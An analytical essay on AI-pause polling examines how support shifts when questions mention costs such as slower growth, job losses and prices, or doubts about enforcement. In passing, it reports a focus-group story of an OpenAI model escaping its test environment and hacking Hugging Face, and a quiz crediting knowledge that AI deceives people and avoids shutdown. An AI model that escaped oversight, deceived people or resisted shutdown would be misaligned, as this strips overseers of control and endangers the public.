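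If support stayed near two-thirds when people read about the five-year delay, and most of them said they believed it, that would be better evidence than any existing poll that the public accepts the delay. If support held only among people who didn't believe in the delay, the result would be weak evidence of what anyone was willing to give up.

The experiment is affordable if the effect is large. A total of 1,490 people, or about 370 per version, would give the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 65% to 55% between any two versions. Detecting a fall to 60% would take a total of nearly 5,900. The pollster should also announce the main comparisons in advance, because three comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, can have a combined risk of up to 15%.

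Some background questions would show whose support changed. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* asks people whether AI will affect them personally in the workplace, policing or warfare, and whether the effect will be good or bad, before they compare proposals for regulating it. A survey about cures could ask the same about medicine, and also whether anyone in the respondent's family has had cancer. Asking beforehand might remind everyone of the benefits, including the group that isn't supposed to hear about them. Asking afterwards avoids that, but the version people have just read might affect what they say they expect from AI. The family question is less affected, because reading about a delayed drug doesn't change whether a relative has had cancer.

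## When the cost is growth, jobs or prices

Slower growth, lost jobs and higher prices affect support for an AI slowdown differently. Slower growth is a drawback of holding AI back, but most people associate job losses with AI advancing, so mentioning jobs usually strengthens the case for a slowdown. Prices could move opinion either way, because AI might make many goods cheaper while its data centers make electricity more expensive.

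### Growth without higher pay

In a January 2024 question, Verasight told people that faster AI development would make "our economies richer", and about twice as many leaned toward slowing down as toward speeding up. The gap was a little wider among those with firm views, with 24% fully favoring a slowdown and 10% fully favoring speeding up. But the question included several other considerations, so the result doesn't show how much growth mattered. People may also doubt that richer "economies" would make them richer.

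The polling company Public First found signs of this doubt in its 2024 survey of Americans. In *What does the public think about AI?*, Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024) report that the most widely recognized benefits of AI were faster scientific progress and higher productivity. Higher wages for workers came last, at 7%. Dupont and colleagues write that only these people thought AI was likely to raise wages. That slightly overstates the result, because the question asked people to pick "important benefits" from a list, and someone could expect slightly higher wages without picking them. Still, last place suggests that few people connect AI's productivity with their own pay.

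Expecting higher productivity but not higher pay is perfectly consistent. Average pay is

$$w=\frac{sY}{N}$$

where $Y$ is national income, $s$ is the share that goes to workers and $N$ is the number of workers. Suppose AI raises national income by 10% and the number of workers doesn't change. If workers' share falls from 60% to about 54.5%, average pay stays where it was and business owners receive the whole gain.

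To a worker who expects this, an "even if" question about "slower economic growth" describes a loss to the country but not to them. A question about missing a $2,000-a-year pay rise would probably be a harder test of support for a slowdown.

By 2026 many people doubted that AI would bring growth, or at least that the growth would be widely shared. In March, the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked 2,716 people how much they trusted leaders in government and technology who say AI will bring productivity "that benefits everyone". According to the firm's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), 36% trusted the claim and 56% distrusted it. Some may have distrusted the leaders rather than the forecast. But more Americans also expected AI to affect the economy negatively than positively in a YouGov poll with The Economist in late May and early June, which didn't attribute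 any claim to leaders. People who expect AI to harm the economy would see a slowdown as a way to protect growth.

Fortune (2026) reports a Milken-Harris survey in which 68% of business leaders expected to be better off in five years, compared with 27% of workers. Business leaders would therefore feel they were giving up the most in a slowdown, but they are a small part of any national sample.

People also had modest expectations of superintelligence, the kind of AI that Sanders and Casar want to ban. Only about 30% of people in Public First's survey thought it was likely to accelerate growth radically, while 47% thought it was likely to seek power for itself and 40% thought it was likely to try to destroy human civilization.

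The one argument Public First found that put restraint in second place was about China. When people had to choose, 43% wanted the United States to stay at the technological frontier, while 35% wanted it to develop AI responsibly, even if it slowed down and other countries such as China took the lead. So a named downside can outweigh caution, at least for some people. Dupont and colleagues don't report a matching question about growth, which would show whether a weaker economy worries people as much as a Chinese lead.

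### Jobs as a reason to slow down

In its survey of 3 May, AIPI asked voters whether AI's biggest effect would be "creating more economic growth" or "destroying good jobs". Voters chose the jobs answer by 70% to 30%, and Republicans chose it by 77% to 23%. The question had no "not sure" option, and the two effects can happen together, since a company can grow by replacing its workers with software.

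Other polls got similar results with different questions. In Public First's 2024 survey, 59% thought AI was likely to increase unemployment. In March 2026, about six in ten registered voters told Fox News they expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, according to Fortune (2026). Quinnipiac University reported the same month that seven in ten Americans thought AI would cut jobs. The wording of AIPI's question therefore doesn't seem to explain its 70% result.

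AIPI's survey also shows that some people who expected growth wanted AI progress to be slower. Since 83% of the same voters chose "slower", at least 13% of the sample did so while expecting growth to be the main effect, which is more than two-fifths of everyone who expected mainly growth. But the question about pace had no middle option, so this is weak evidence that people accept slower growth.

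Most people seem to worry about the economy in general rather than their own jobs. Fortune reports that 18% of US workers thought new technology was at least somewhat likely to eliminate their current job within five years, up from 15% in 2025. But workers who keep their jobs can still end up worse off. In a June 2026 Ipsos survey for the Groundwork Collaborative, two-thirds of workers expected AI to make working life worse by eliminating jobs and adding pressure. Just 6% expected workers to benefit most from AI, according to NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026).

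HarrisX and Merit America, a nonprofit that trains workers, surveyed people who earn less than $50,000 a year. Of those, 70% said they would stop the development of AI that could eliminate a lot of jobs, according to Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026). Only 49% thought they could lose their own job to AI, so at least 21% would stop such AI without thinking their own job was at risk. At least 18% saw potential in AI but would still stop the kind that could eliminate a lot of jobs.

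Voters in general are less willing to ban automation. The Argument, a US magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 and found that they opposed a ban on automation in most industries (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, which the magazine says are already the most exposed to AI.

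The two results don't necessarily conflict. Low-paid workers may have more to fear, and the HarrisX question included the job losses in the description. A ban on automation also differs from a halt to AI development, since it restricts how businesses use the technology they already have. A voter might want slower progress in AI and still object to the government barring a hospital from automating its billing.

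Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it affect their own lives, and that opinion could then move quickly. That would explain the two exceptions, and it fits the labor market so far. Fortune reported that the Budget Lab at Yale, which tracks the market monthly, had found that its measures of exposure to AI were flat, within historical ranges or continuing on existing trends.

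Worry about jobs may also lead people to support help for those who lose them. In the 2024 Public First survey, 56% wanted a stronger safety net for workers affected by AI right away, and 52% wanted government-sponsored retraining. Only 22% wanted an immediate ban on new AI research, and 35% called that a bad idea. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research asked how the government should protect Americans from AI job losses, and 54% chose creating good jobs, 17% chose direct payments and 15% chose no intervention. Slowing AI wasn't an option, so the results don't show how many people would have preferred it.

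### How "eliminating jobs" loads a question

In March 2026, Blue Rose Research asked another question about jobs, which critics found badly slanted. It surveyed 6,594 people through online panels about the government's priority in managing AI. Of these, 58% chose help for workers who lose their jobs to AI, 20% chose incentives for tech companies and 22% weren't sure. Among Trump voters, help for workers led incentives for companies by 50% to 24%.

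The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favors rapid adoption of new technology, calls the question a false choice in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026). It argues that the wording assumes workers and companies can gain only at each other's expense, although productivity has raised living standards over time. It also points out that Blue Rose Research was looking for messages that increase support for Democrats. One video script in Blue Rose's presentation claims that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years, a figure that ITIF says has no credible basis.

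On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, a commenter showed how easily a pollster could slant the question the other way. The table sets that version beside the original and two shortened quotations of it:

| Version | Appeal of helping workers | Cost of helping workers | Appeal of helping companies | Cost of helping companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research's original | New jobs and basic benefits for people who lose work to AI | Lower profits for tech companies | Innovation that puts America ahead of the rest of the world | Companies profit while eliminating American jobs |
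| As quoted by Gizmodo | Help for people who lose work to AI | None | Same as the original | Same as the original |
| As quoted by ITIF | Help for American workers | Lower profits for tech companies | None beyond the incentives themselves | Companies profit while eliminating jobs |
| Hacker News commenter's reversal | Resources for workers displaced by AI | Possibly less efficiency and slower innovation | Rapid innovation and American leadership | None |

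The original wording is more balanced than either quotation suggests. Gizmodo left out the clause about lower profits, which is the only drawback given for helping workers. Hacker News readers who complained about the wording had seen that shortened version. ITIF kept the clause but replaced the promise of American leadership with an ellipsis, so the companies' option had little in its favor.

The original is still lopsided, because the two losses it describes fall on different people. Few voters would suffer if tech companies earned less, but almost anyone could imagine losing a job. The reversed version leans the other way, describing help for workers as redistribution that may slow innovation without mentioning that anyone might lose work because of the companies' innovations. The commenter joked that it would produce a headline about Americans recognizing AI as a source of broad prosperity.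 That is a guess, but the new wording would very likely reduce support for helping workers.

Neither version measures support for slowing AI. A government could pay for retraining, tax AI companies heavily and still let them develop AI as fast as they liked. To test what people would give up for a slowdown, a question would have to describe the jobs a slowdown would eliminate or prevent, such as work building data centers or positions at new companies that AI would have made possible. It would also have to mention the existing jobs a slowdown might protect. Respondents would then have to weigh the lost jobs against the protected ones, and their answers would be less predictable.

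### Speeches about growth and job losses

One large experiment compared what happens when people hear about AI's economic benefits, its harms or both. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. They preregistered the experiment, which means that they recorded their plans publicly in advance. They recruited people from opt-in panels and randomly assigned them to read one of three short speeches by a fictitious politician, or no speech at all:

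- The **optimistic** speech said that automation and AI would raise productivity, create new jobs and expand the economy. The politician promised policies to promote the technology and said that "misplaced fears" must not stop it.
- The **pessimistic** speech said that there would be fewer jobs, worse working conditions and lower wages, with the benefits going to "tech tycoons". The politician promised to protect workers.
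- The **balanced** speech said that the future was uncertain, described both sets of effects and promised both kinds of policy.

Participants who read a speech had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue. All participants then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI. Among those who read no speech, 64% said yes. The table shows how the speeches changed the answers, after adjusting for traits such as age, education and occupation.

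| Speech | Wanted intervention, all three countries | Wanted intervention, United States | Gave job losses as a reason, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −5.7 points | −3.3 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | +2.8 points | +7.3 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +6.3 points | +11.5 points |

In the United States, a whole speech about growth and new jobs reduced demand for intervention by about 6 points. The margin of error is about 4 points, so the true effect could be from about 2 to 10 points. If support for a pause fell by the same amount, it would drop from about 67% to 61%.

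The effect was less certain in the full sample. There was no clear drop in Germany or Italy, although Battiston and colleagues found no reliable difference between the countries. They say their results hold up in simpler tests without the adjustments, but the simpler test of this result gives a p-value of 0.095. If the speech had no effect, a result at least this large would occur by chance nearly one time in ten, which falls short of the usual standard of one in twenty.

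The balanced speech is more relevant to a real debate, where voters would hear from both sides. It raised demand for intervention by 4 points overall, even though it included the economic benefits. In the United States, the increase was small enough to be due to chance. Mentioning growth alongside job losses at best canceled out the effect of mentioning job losses.

This is an imperfect test of support for restraint, because "intervene" could also mean helping AI along. The optimistic speech promised that kind of help, so some people it persuaded might have said yes to intervention for that reason. The speech could therefore have reduced support for restrictions more than the table suggests. But when a later question asked about specific policies, support for constraints on big tech companies rose slightly after all three speeches, including the optimistic one. That category combined stronger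 regulation of AI and social media with breaking up monopolies. Reading any speech may have made people more inclined to support action.

Battiston and colleagues also asked people beforehand how they thought the technology would affect jobs. The optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention only among people who had started out pessimistic. People who already expected growth had presumably taken it into account before they read the speech, whereas the pessimists learned something new. A question that names slower growth as a cost might likewise have its largest effect on people who had never thought of AI as a source of growth, if they found the claim believable.

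When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining differences between the groups. This supports the skeptics' view that many opinions about AI policy are shallow, although a single speech is much less exposure than a political campaign. The optimistic and balanced speeches also made people about 3 points less willing to sign any petition about AI. A campaign that talked about benefits might therefore reduce opponents' enthusiasm more than it changed their opinions.

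### Messages that campaigners have tested

Message tests show which arguments people find persuasive, but usually not how many would change their view of a policy. The research firm Engagious ran focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. In its "dial tests", participants turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see how they respond to each sentence.

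Engagious did test messages about benefits, in a "techno-optimistic" script meant to represent opponents of regulation. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that participants didn't believe many of the claims about rapid improvements in health, food production and the economy, and weren't impressed by the idea of AI as an endlessly patient tutor for children. This fits the distrust that Blue Rose Research found, but Engagious gives no scores or number of participants. It was also looking for a convincing argument for safety rules and calls the opposing arguments "weak", so supporters of fast development might have written a stronger script.

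The safety script had a similar problem at first. In July it relied on warnings from the heads of AI companies, which didn't convince conservatives that catastrophic risks were plausible. In August Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many participants were horrified and no longer found the risks far-fetched. The benefits script might also improve if it described a medicine that AI had already helped to find, or a town where it had created well-paid work. The dial tests show that people doubt sweeping promises about the economy, and they might respond differently to an example they could check.

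Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested only messages about harm. They showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people saw four random messages and chose the ones that would make them most and least likely to take action, such as signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

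This method, called maximum difference scaling, ranks messages against each other. It can't show whether any of them would make people act, since one message will rank first even if nobody finds any of them persuasive. Trippenbach and colleagues also included no message about benefits, so their results can't show how a warning about jobs would fare against a promise of growth. Their focus groups give another reason for caution, because participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position.

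These results suggest that economic arguments in general are risky for opponents of a slowdown. Saying that a pause would hurt the economy invites the reply that AI would take people's jobs, the strongest of the six themes that Trippenbach and colleagues tested. Mentioning a delayed cure is less likely to draw that reply.

### Cheaper goods and higher electricity bills

A slowdown could also cost people cheaper goods and services. If AI lets a company do the same work with less labor, competition may force it to pass some of the savings on to customers. Let $c$ be labor's share of the cost, $r$ the share of labor that AI saves, and $k$ the share of the savings that reaches customers. The price then falls by roughly

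$$k \times c \times r$$

Suppose labor makes up 70% of the cost of preparing a tax return, AI saves 30% of that labor, and customers get half the savings. The price falls by 10.5%, or $21 on a $200 return. A pause that delayed the software by two years would cost a customer about $42.

Many people would doubt they would ever see the $21. In a December 2025 survey of 6,265 people, Blue Rose Research found that 61% thought life had become less affordable over the past year. In the same survey, 56% said big corporations were raising prices unfairly and the government should impose stronger controls, while 22% said controls would make things worse. These questions weren't about AI, but someone who thinks companies overcharge whenever they can will probably expect $k$ to be close to zero.

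A promise of lower prices also raises the issue of jobs, because the savings in the example come from needing fewer hours of a tax preparer's time. ITIF openly argues that solving the affordability crisis requires higher productivity, which eliminates some jobs and lowers prices. A poll question that explained why AI would make services cheaper would therefore remind respondents of job losses, their greatest fear about AI. Leaving out the explanation would get a more favorable response, but it would hide those losses from respondents.

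The experiments and polls above mostly leave prices out. Battiston and colleagues list lower prices among the possible gains from AI, but their optimistic speech doesn't mention them. The University of Maryland's survey mentioned higher prices only as part of a longer argument against AI tests, so the results don't show how much prices mattered.

People are more likely to already connect AI with electricity prices than with other prices, and this connection works in favor of restraint. Fortune (2026) writes that AI's growing demand for power has sharply increased Americans' utility bills. This is a journalist's statement, not a poll result, and AI's share of any increase varies by region. Awareness has probably grown quickly, since only about a third of respondents to Public First's 2024 survey were familiar with the possibility that AI could significantly increase electricity use.

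YouGov reports that 60% of Americans would oppose building data centers in their community and 24% would support it. Opposition is 64% among Democrats, 63% among independents and 52% among Republicans. Higher bills are only one possible reason, and AIPI's questions about local data centers don't separate them from the others.

A pause on training more powerful AI wouldn't necessarily lower electricity bills. Companies also use data centers to run the models they have already built, and demand for those models could keep growing during a pause. A survey question that listed lower bills as a benefit of a pause would therefore describe an effect that might not happen. Similarly, a question that listed cheaper services as a benefit would be accurate only if companies passed on their savings.

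Even if AI both raised electricity bills and lowered other prices, people would notice the higher bills much more. A household that spends $50,000 a year would lose $180 if AI added $15 a month to its electricity bill. If AI also made everything else half a percent cheaper, the household would save about $250 and come out ahead. But it would get an electricity bill every month, with no similar reminder that groceries would otherwise have cost a little more.

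## When the question doubts that a halt could be enforced

A pause that worked would mean delayed cures and smaller pay rises. Opponents also argue that a pause wouldn't work, so people would bear some of those losses and gain little safety. That objection combines three doubts: whether other countries would comply, whether anyone could detect violations, and whether AI development can be stopped at all. The table gives an invented sentence for each, which a pollster could add to a question about a pause.

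| Doubt | Invented wording | What a person who accepts it might still want |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | "China has not agreed to pause." | A pause that starts once China joins |
| Detection | "Inspectors could not reliably tell whether a country was secretly training a banned system." | A pause that starts once inspectors have better tools |
| Inevitability | "Somebody will build these systems sooner or later, whatever governments do." | More time to prepare |

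People can hold one doubt without the others. Someone might expect China to sign a treaty and still think inspectors would never find a hidden data center.

Pollsters rarely distinguish between these doubts, and many don't raise any of them. AIPI's question about a temporary ban includes none, and the published account of the Data for Progress poll doesn't show whether respondents heard any.

### Whether other countries would comply

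In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked voters whether the United States should work with other countries on shared safety standards for the most advanced AI. Supporters argued that the dangers cross borders and that shared rules would stop companies from moving to countries with weaker ones. Opponents argued that international agreements could constrain American AI, give foreign governments influence over US companies, and slow progress "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". Among the voters, 55% supported the standards, 26% opposed them, and 19% were unsure.

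Support for the domestic safety measures in the same survey ranged from 59% to 71%. Compared with the least popular of those, government testing of advanced models, the international standards lost support only among Republicans:

| Group | Support government testing | Support international standards | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 56% | 55% | −1 |
| Independents | 56% | 60% | +4 |
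| Republicans | 65% | 49% | −16 |

Republicans may have been reacting to the point about China, but they may equally have disliked the idea of foreign governments influencing American companies, which is unrelated to compliance. Some may also have supported the testing because the Trump administration was already doing it.

Even if the China clause did cause the drop, the question describes a mild form of the problem. Supporters argued for coordinating with allies, so China would be staying out of the agreement rather than signing it and cheating. American companies that met the standards could also keep building more powerful systems. Under a pause, they would have to stop while China continued, which might lower support further.

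An older AIPI survey tested a starker version, the argument that the United States should build powerful AI because China will build it anyway. People who make this "better us than China" argument assume that China wouldn't comply with a halt. YouGov put the argument to 1,118 Americans in five different questions in September 2023, and Vox reports that a majority rejected it every time. For example, 67% wanted limits on the power of AI models despite the risk that American companies would fall behind China, and 14% disagreed.

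That is as much support as a pause usually gets when the question mentions no drawback. In the same survey, 63% said regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence, so support for limiting AI's power wasn't obviously lower when the question mentioned the risk of falling behind China, although the two policies differ. The result would be more convincing if Vox had given figures for the other four questions. The question also mentions only a risk of falling behind, so respondents can assume that China would slow down too. A question saying that China had refused to stop would rule out that assumption.

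The America's New Majority Project poll also mentioned Chinese compliance, but it included a warning about Chinese leadership in AI as well, so we can't tell how much of its 16-point fall came from doubts about compliance.

### Whether anyone could enforce the rule

The only AI question here that mentions difficulty of enforcement is about exports. In its 3 May survey, the AI Policy Institute asked whether Congress should make it illegal to export powerful AI models to China and other potential adversaries. Opponents objected that the controls threatened American innovation, favored large companies over small ones, and would be hard to enforce "without threatening open source AI models and increasing the cost of AI". Voters supported the ban by 64% to 13%, and 23% didn't know.

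The last objection is that the government could enforce the ban, but doing so would restrict open source models and increase the cost of AI. Open source models are ones that developers publish for anyone to use and alter. Once a model is online, people in any country can download it, so an effective export ban would have to restrict publication. When AIPI next asked whether powerful models should be open source, 56% said no and 15% said yes, so over half the sample wanted the restriction that had been presented to them as a drawback. The phrase "increasing the cost of AI" is also vague, since it could mean a company's expenses or a customer's subscription.

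AIPI asked about export controls again in June 2026. This time the question cited critics who said that controls could make US companies less competitive and push other countries to build their own AI industries, and it raised no doubts about enforcement. Support was again 64%, with 16% opposed. If doubts about enforcement had greatly reduced support for the earlier proposal, support for the later one should have been higher. The comparison is loose, though, because the second question also covered hardware and the surveys were about two years apart.

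People may even treat evasion as a reason for tougher rules. The May survey also asked about restricting Chinese companies' access to American cloud computing (computers rented over the internet). Supporters argued that Chinese companies could use these rented computers to get around the controls on advanced chips. Respondents favored the restriction by 61% to 10%. If a pollster told people that companies could evade a pause, some might likewise ask for stricter inspections rather than an end to the pause.

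Support for an export ban is still weak evidence of support for a pause. An export ban denies something to a rival but lets Americans keep their AI and whatever medicines or growth it brings, while a pause takes these from Americans too. The government can also enforce an export ban largely by acting against companies in its jurisdiction, but a worldwide pause needs cooperation from governments that may not want inspectors.

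Partial failure is also less serious for an export ban. If it stops 95% of shipments, it has done most of its job. Now suppose a worldwide pause covers ten developers, each with an independent 95% chance of complying. The chance that all ten comply is

$$0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$$

so there is a 40% chance that at least one breaks the pause. If a single dangerous system could cause a catastrophe, one violation may be enough. Supporters of a pause can reply that a developer working in secret would probably move more slowly, and that the delay is worth having. But a voter can't get from "export controls leak a little" to "a pause would leak a little" without thinking about this difference.

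### What the nuclear-freeze polls found

In the early 1980s, campaigners wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Polls on this "nuclear freeze" show how people answer when they favor a halt but doubt that the other side would allow inspections.

Gallup interviewed 1,540 adults in May 1983 for the National Association of Evangelicals. According to Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* (1983), the poll asked about an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union for "an immediate, verifiable freeze ...". Support was 60% among evangelicals and 75% among everyone else. Evangelicals made up 17% of the sample, so overall support was about 72%.

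Yet 76% of evangelicals, and a similar share of the public, did not believe that the Soviets would agree to on-site inspection, which a verifiable freeze required. So at least about 48% of the public, or about two-thirds of all supporters, must have supported an agreement that they didn't think was available. Jim Bell, who analyzed the results, said people tended to treat the question as hypothetical. Only 22% of the public would have supported a freeze by the United States alone.

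Because the question said "verifiable", people were asked to assume that inspections would work. Californians were asked to assume the same in November 1982, when they voted for a freeze "in a way that can be checked and verified by both sides". Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982), written by an opponent of the freeze, argues that verification would be extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. A voter could have agreed with that and still voted yes, because the measure called only for a freeze that both sides could check.

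An AI pause question that includes "verifiable" or "enforceable" would have the same defect. Leaving the word out isn't neutral either, because respondents then have to guess whether the pause would hold, just as people in the informal Prolific survey had to guess whether other countries would join.

The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage* (1982) reports a larger drop, from 72% support for a freeze to 30% if it would give the Soviets an advantage. The article doesn't give the question's wording, and an advantage could come from the agreement's terms as well as from cheating, so the poll can't show how much doubts about enforcement mattered.

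The 67% in AIPI's 2023 survey suggests that support for an AI pause if China kept going would be higher than the roughly one-fifth in the Gallup poll on nuclear weapons. There is a good reason for the two issues to differ. A country's nuclear weapons are supposed to protect it by deterring an attack, so giving up new ones while its rivals keep building them might make it less safe. People who fear that AI will escape human control think an American system could harm Americans even if no other country had one, so for them, stopping at home removes part of the danger. The nuclear comparison is closer for people who mainly fear a hostile country's AI.

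### How much certainty people want

The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported in January that 58% of people would have demanded absolute certainty that the Soviets were complying with an arms agreement, while 39% would have accepted less. Even among those who thought the Soviets couldn't be trusted, almost a third would have accepted incomplete verification. So people who distrust the other side don't always reject an agreement that can't be fully verified.

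No inspection system can offer absolute certainty. If inspectors have a chance $d$ of finding a hidden site each year, the chance that they find it within $n$ years is

$$1-(1-d)^n$$

If inspectors have a 50% chance of finding a violation each year ($d$ = 50%), they have a 97% chance of finding it within five years. That might be enough for a missile factory, since a country needs years to build a large arsenal, but it could be useless for AI if a developer can finish training a banned system within months. Telling respondents that inspectors "would eventually detect violations" would therefore reassure them more than it should.

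No AI poll appears to have varied whether inspectors could verify a treaty. A single poll could test doubts about both verification and compliance. The pollster would describe a pause treaty to everyone, telling a random half that China had signed it and the other half that China had refused. The pollster would then split the whole sample at random again, telling one half that inspectors could detect secret training and the other half that they couldn't. Because each comparison would use the whole sample, 2,940 people would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop in support from 65% to 60% caused by either doubt.

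Detection should matter more to respondents when China has signed the treaty, because nobody needs inspectors to discover that a country outside it is still building AI. If respondents cared just as much about inspections whether or not China had signed, they might be reacting to any bad news about the treaty. Checking this properly would take about four times as many respondents.

### Who would do the enforcing

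People's confidence in enforcement may depend on who is in charge. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults from March and April 2025. When rating the importance of monitoring and oversight of the most capable AI, 78% gave it at least six out of ten, and 48% gave it a ten. Respondents were then asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The options included the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership and a multinational partnership.

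"None of the above" was the most popular single answer. More than half of those who chose an institution picked one of the two partnerships, which is surprising given that 72% of the sample rated their concern about China leading the world in AI at six or higher.

A regression estimated the link between each trait and people's choices while holding the other traits constant. Each additional point of concern about China was associated with about 14% higher odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above", and about 11% higher odds of choosing private firms. Concern about China had no clear link with choosing a multinational partnership, so it went with more trust in American institutions but not clearly with less trust in international ones. Each additional point of importance given to monitoring was associated with about 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership.

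Sargent and colleagues interpret these answers as views on oversight, but running an AI system and policing it are different jobs. A person might trust a company to operate a model and want a government agency to inspect it. Sargent and colleagues also treat "none of the above" as having no opinion. Some people who chose it probably meant that they trusted none of the listed institutions, and they could have strong doubts about enforcement. They weren't simply against oversight, because "no oversight necessary" was a separate option.

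The Future of Life Institute reports that international scientific organizations were the top choice to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI in its autumn 2025 survey. But Bryson Gillette, the firm that ran the survey, found that one in five adults trusted no source for guidance on AI safety, rising to 30% among those who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact. These people may support a pause but have little faith in anyone who would enforce it.

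### Whether AI can be stopped at all

In the same survey, 64% of the 2,000 respondents supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, but around half expected such AI to arrive "quickly with minimal safeguards". At least about 14% must therefore have supported the pause while expecting roughly the opposite.

Respondents were even more certain that companies would build such systems. For expert-level AI, which performs as well as skilled people across many tasks, 75% thought somebody would develop it and 15% thought something would prevent it. For superhuman AI, the figures were 67% and 23%. Some of those who expected prevention may have been thinking of technical limits rather than government action, so fewer than 23% may have expected a successful ban. The descriptions respondents read beforehand also mentioned that several companies were trying to build these systems,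 which may have made success seem more likely.

If believing that AI is inevitable made people give up on restraint, those who most expected superhuman AI should have been the least keen to hold it back. The opposite was true when Bryson Gillette grouped people by their score on a quiz about what AI can already do:

| Quiz score | Want superhuman AI never built, or only once it is shown to be safe | Expect it to be developed | Expect it to be prevented | Smallest possible share who want restraint and expect development |
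|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 72% | 77% | 15% | 49% |
| Moderate | 64% | 66% | 24% | 30% |
| Low | 49% | 54% | 31% | 3% |

At least about half of high scorers both wanted restraint and expected superhuman AI to arrive anyway. The quiz may explain part of this pattern. It gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so people who already thought AI was powerful and dangerous would tend to score well.

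Age shows a similar pattern without that problem. People who wanted restraint were older than average, yet only 14% of people aged 55 and over expected superhuman AI to be prevented, compared with 28% of those under 55. Perhaps people who fear AI also tend to be pessimistic about governments, while those who like it worry that governments will obstruct it.

People can rationally want Congress to mandate a halt while doubting that it will. Someone who thinks companies will build superhuman AI *unless* the law stops them has more reason to want a law than someone who thinks the technology will never work. Only the belief that companies will build it *even if* the law forbids it counts against a halt. The survey asked people what they expected to happen, which doesn't show whether they thought a law would stop companies.

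Even people who think a halt would probably fail can reasonably support it. Let $a$ be the chance that somebody builds a dangerous system without a halt and $b$ the chance that somebody builds it despite one. If $L$ is the harm it would do and $C$ is the cost of the halt, then a halt is worth supporting when

$$(a-b)L > C$$

Suppose a voter puts $a$ at 90% and $b$ at 60%, and thinks the harm would be ten times as large as the cost of the halt. The halt would probably fail, but it would still reduce the expected harm by three times its cost. If the voter instead puts $b$ at 85%, the reduction is only half the cost and the halt isn't worthwhile. A question's statement that a pause "could not be fully enforced" is consistent with either value of $b$.

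Poor enforcement can also change $C$. If Chinese laboratories ignored a pause and used AI to discover a cancer drug, American patients might still get it, perhaps with little delay. But an American company that lost business to those laboratories would still bear the loss. So if a pollster told respondents that other countries would carry on and that a pause would delay new medicines by years, the pollster would need to explain why those countries wouldn't find the medicines first.
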